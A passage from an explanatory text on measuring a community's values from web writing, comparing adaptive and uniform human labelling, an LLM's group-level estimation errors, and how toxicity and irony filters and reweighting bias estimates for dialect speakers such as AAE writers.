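| With an adaptive sample | 6.0 | 95.0% | 7.1 | 93.3% |

Human labels greatly improved the offensiveness estimates but barely changed the average error on politeness, where the model was already fairly accurate. The simpler uniform sample did better on average than the adaptive one, but for people over 50, the group that GPT-5.2 represented worst, the adaptive sample had a slightly lower error on offensiveness (5.2 points against 5.6). Telling the model to answer as a member of a given group could not replace human labels, because its estimated range for offensiveness was then correct only 13.3 per cent of the time.

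Adaptive sampling doesn't automatically collect more labels from minorities, either. In the offensiveness task it collected an average of 6.8 labels from Black annotators, compared with 9.0 under uniform sampling. A researcher who needs a reliable figure for a particular community would do better to reserve enough labels from its members in advance.

The study measured differences between groups of readers, but an estimate of values concerns groups of writers. The same arithmetic applies if the researcher draws a random sample from each writing community and finds people able to judge it. The author is the ideal judge of sincerity but is seldom available, so researchers would usually have to rely on in-group annotators, whose disagreements would carry over into the estimate. Mehrotra and colleagues also point out that this work can burden already marginalised groups the most. They call for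 fair pay and warn that demographic records could reveal annotators' identities.

### What a more lenient filter lets in

Most of these corrections keep more of a community's sincere writing, but some also keep more of its satire. Suppose B's 100,000 sincere statements are again mixed with ironic passages, only 10 per cent of which seem to affirm *V* when read literally. Suppose also that a corrected filter flags 5 per cent of the sincere statements, whatever their dialect. The next table shows how the estimate for B, which should be 70 per cent, changes with the share of irony the filter still catches.

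| Filter | With 20,000 ironic passages | With 50,000 ironic passages |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected, catches 80% of irony | 67.6% | 64.3% |
| Corrected, catches 50% of irony | 64.3% | 57.5% |
| Corrected, catches 20% of irony | 61.4% | 52.2% |
| Original biased filter, catches 80% | 60.3% | 55.9% |

Even a weak corrected filter gives a better estimate than the biased one when irony is less common, but when there is a lot of irony, a corrected filter that misses most of it does more harm than the bias it removed. A lower false-positive rate is therefore not enough to show that a correction worked. Testers also need to report how much irony the new filter misses in each variety.

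Reweighting has a similar weakness, because it gives extra weight to everything that resembles the missing text. Native speakers thought that about half of the C4 documents with AAE features were unlikely to be by AAE speakers. Suppose the same is true of B, so that its 20,400 surviving strong-dialect statements are mixed with 20,400 imitations by advertisers and outsiders, of which 10 per cent affirm *V*. Without weights, B's estimate is 49.8 per cent. Inverse-probability weights count each imitation, like each genuine statement, almost three times, and the estimate falls to 47.5 per cent, further from the truth. The researcher would have to remove the imitations before weighting the rest, which again requires people who know the dialect.

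Much abuse is sincere. A man who writes that a certain group doesn't deserve to vote may mean it, and a toxicity filter that removes his post makes the public seem more tolerant than it is. A developer may have good reasons not to want an AI to act on such a view, but the developer can first estimate how common the view is and then exclude it openly, so that other people can see the decision and object to it. A toxicity filter that runs before the estimate excludes the view without recording how many people held it, and may also remove an AAE speaker's complaint about injustice.
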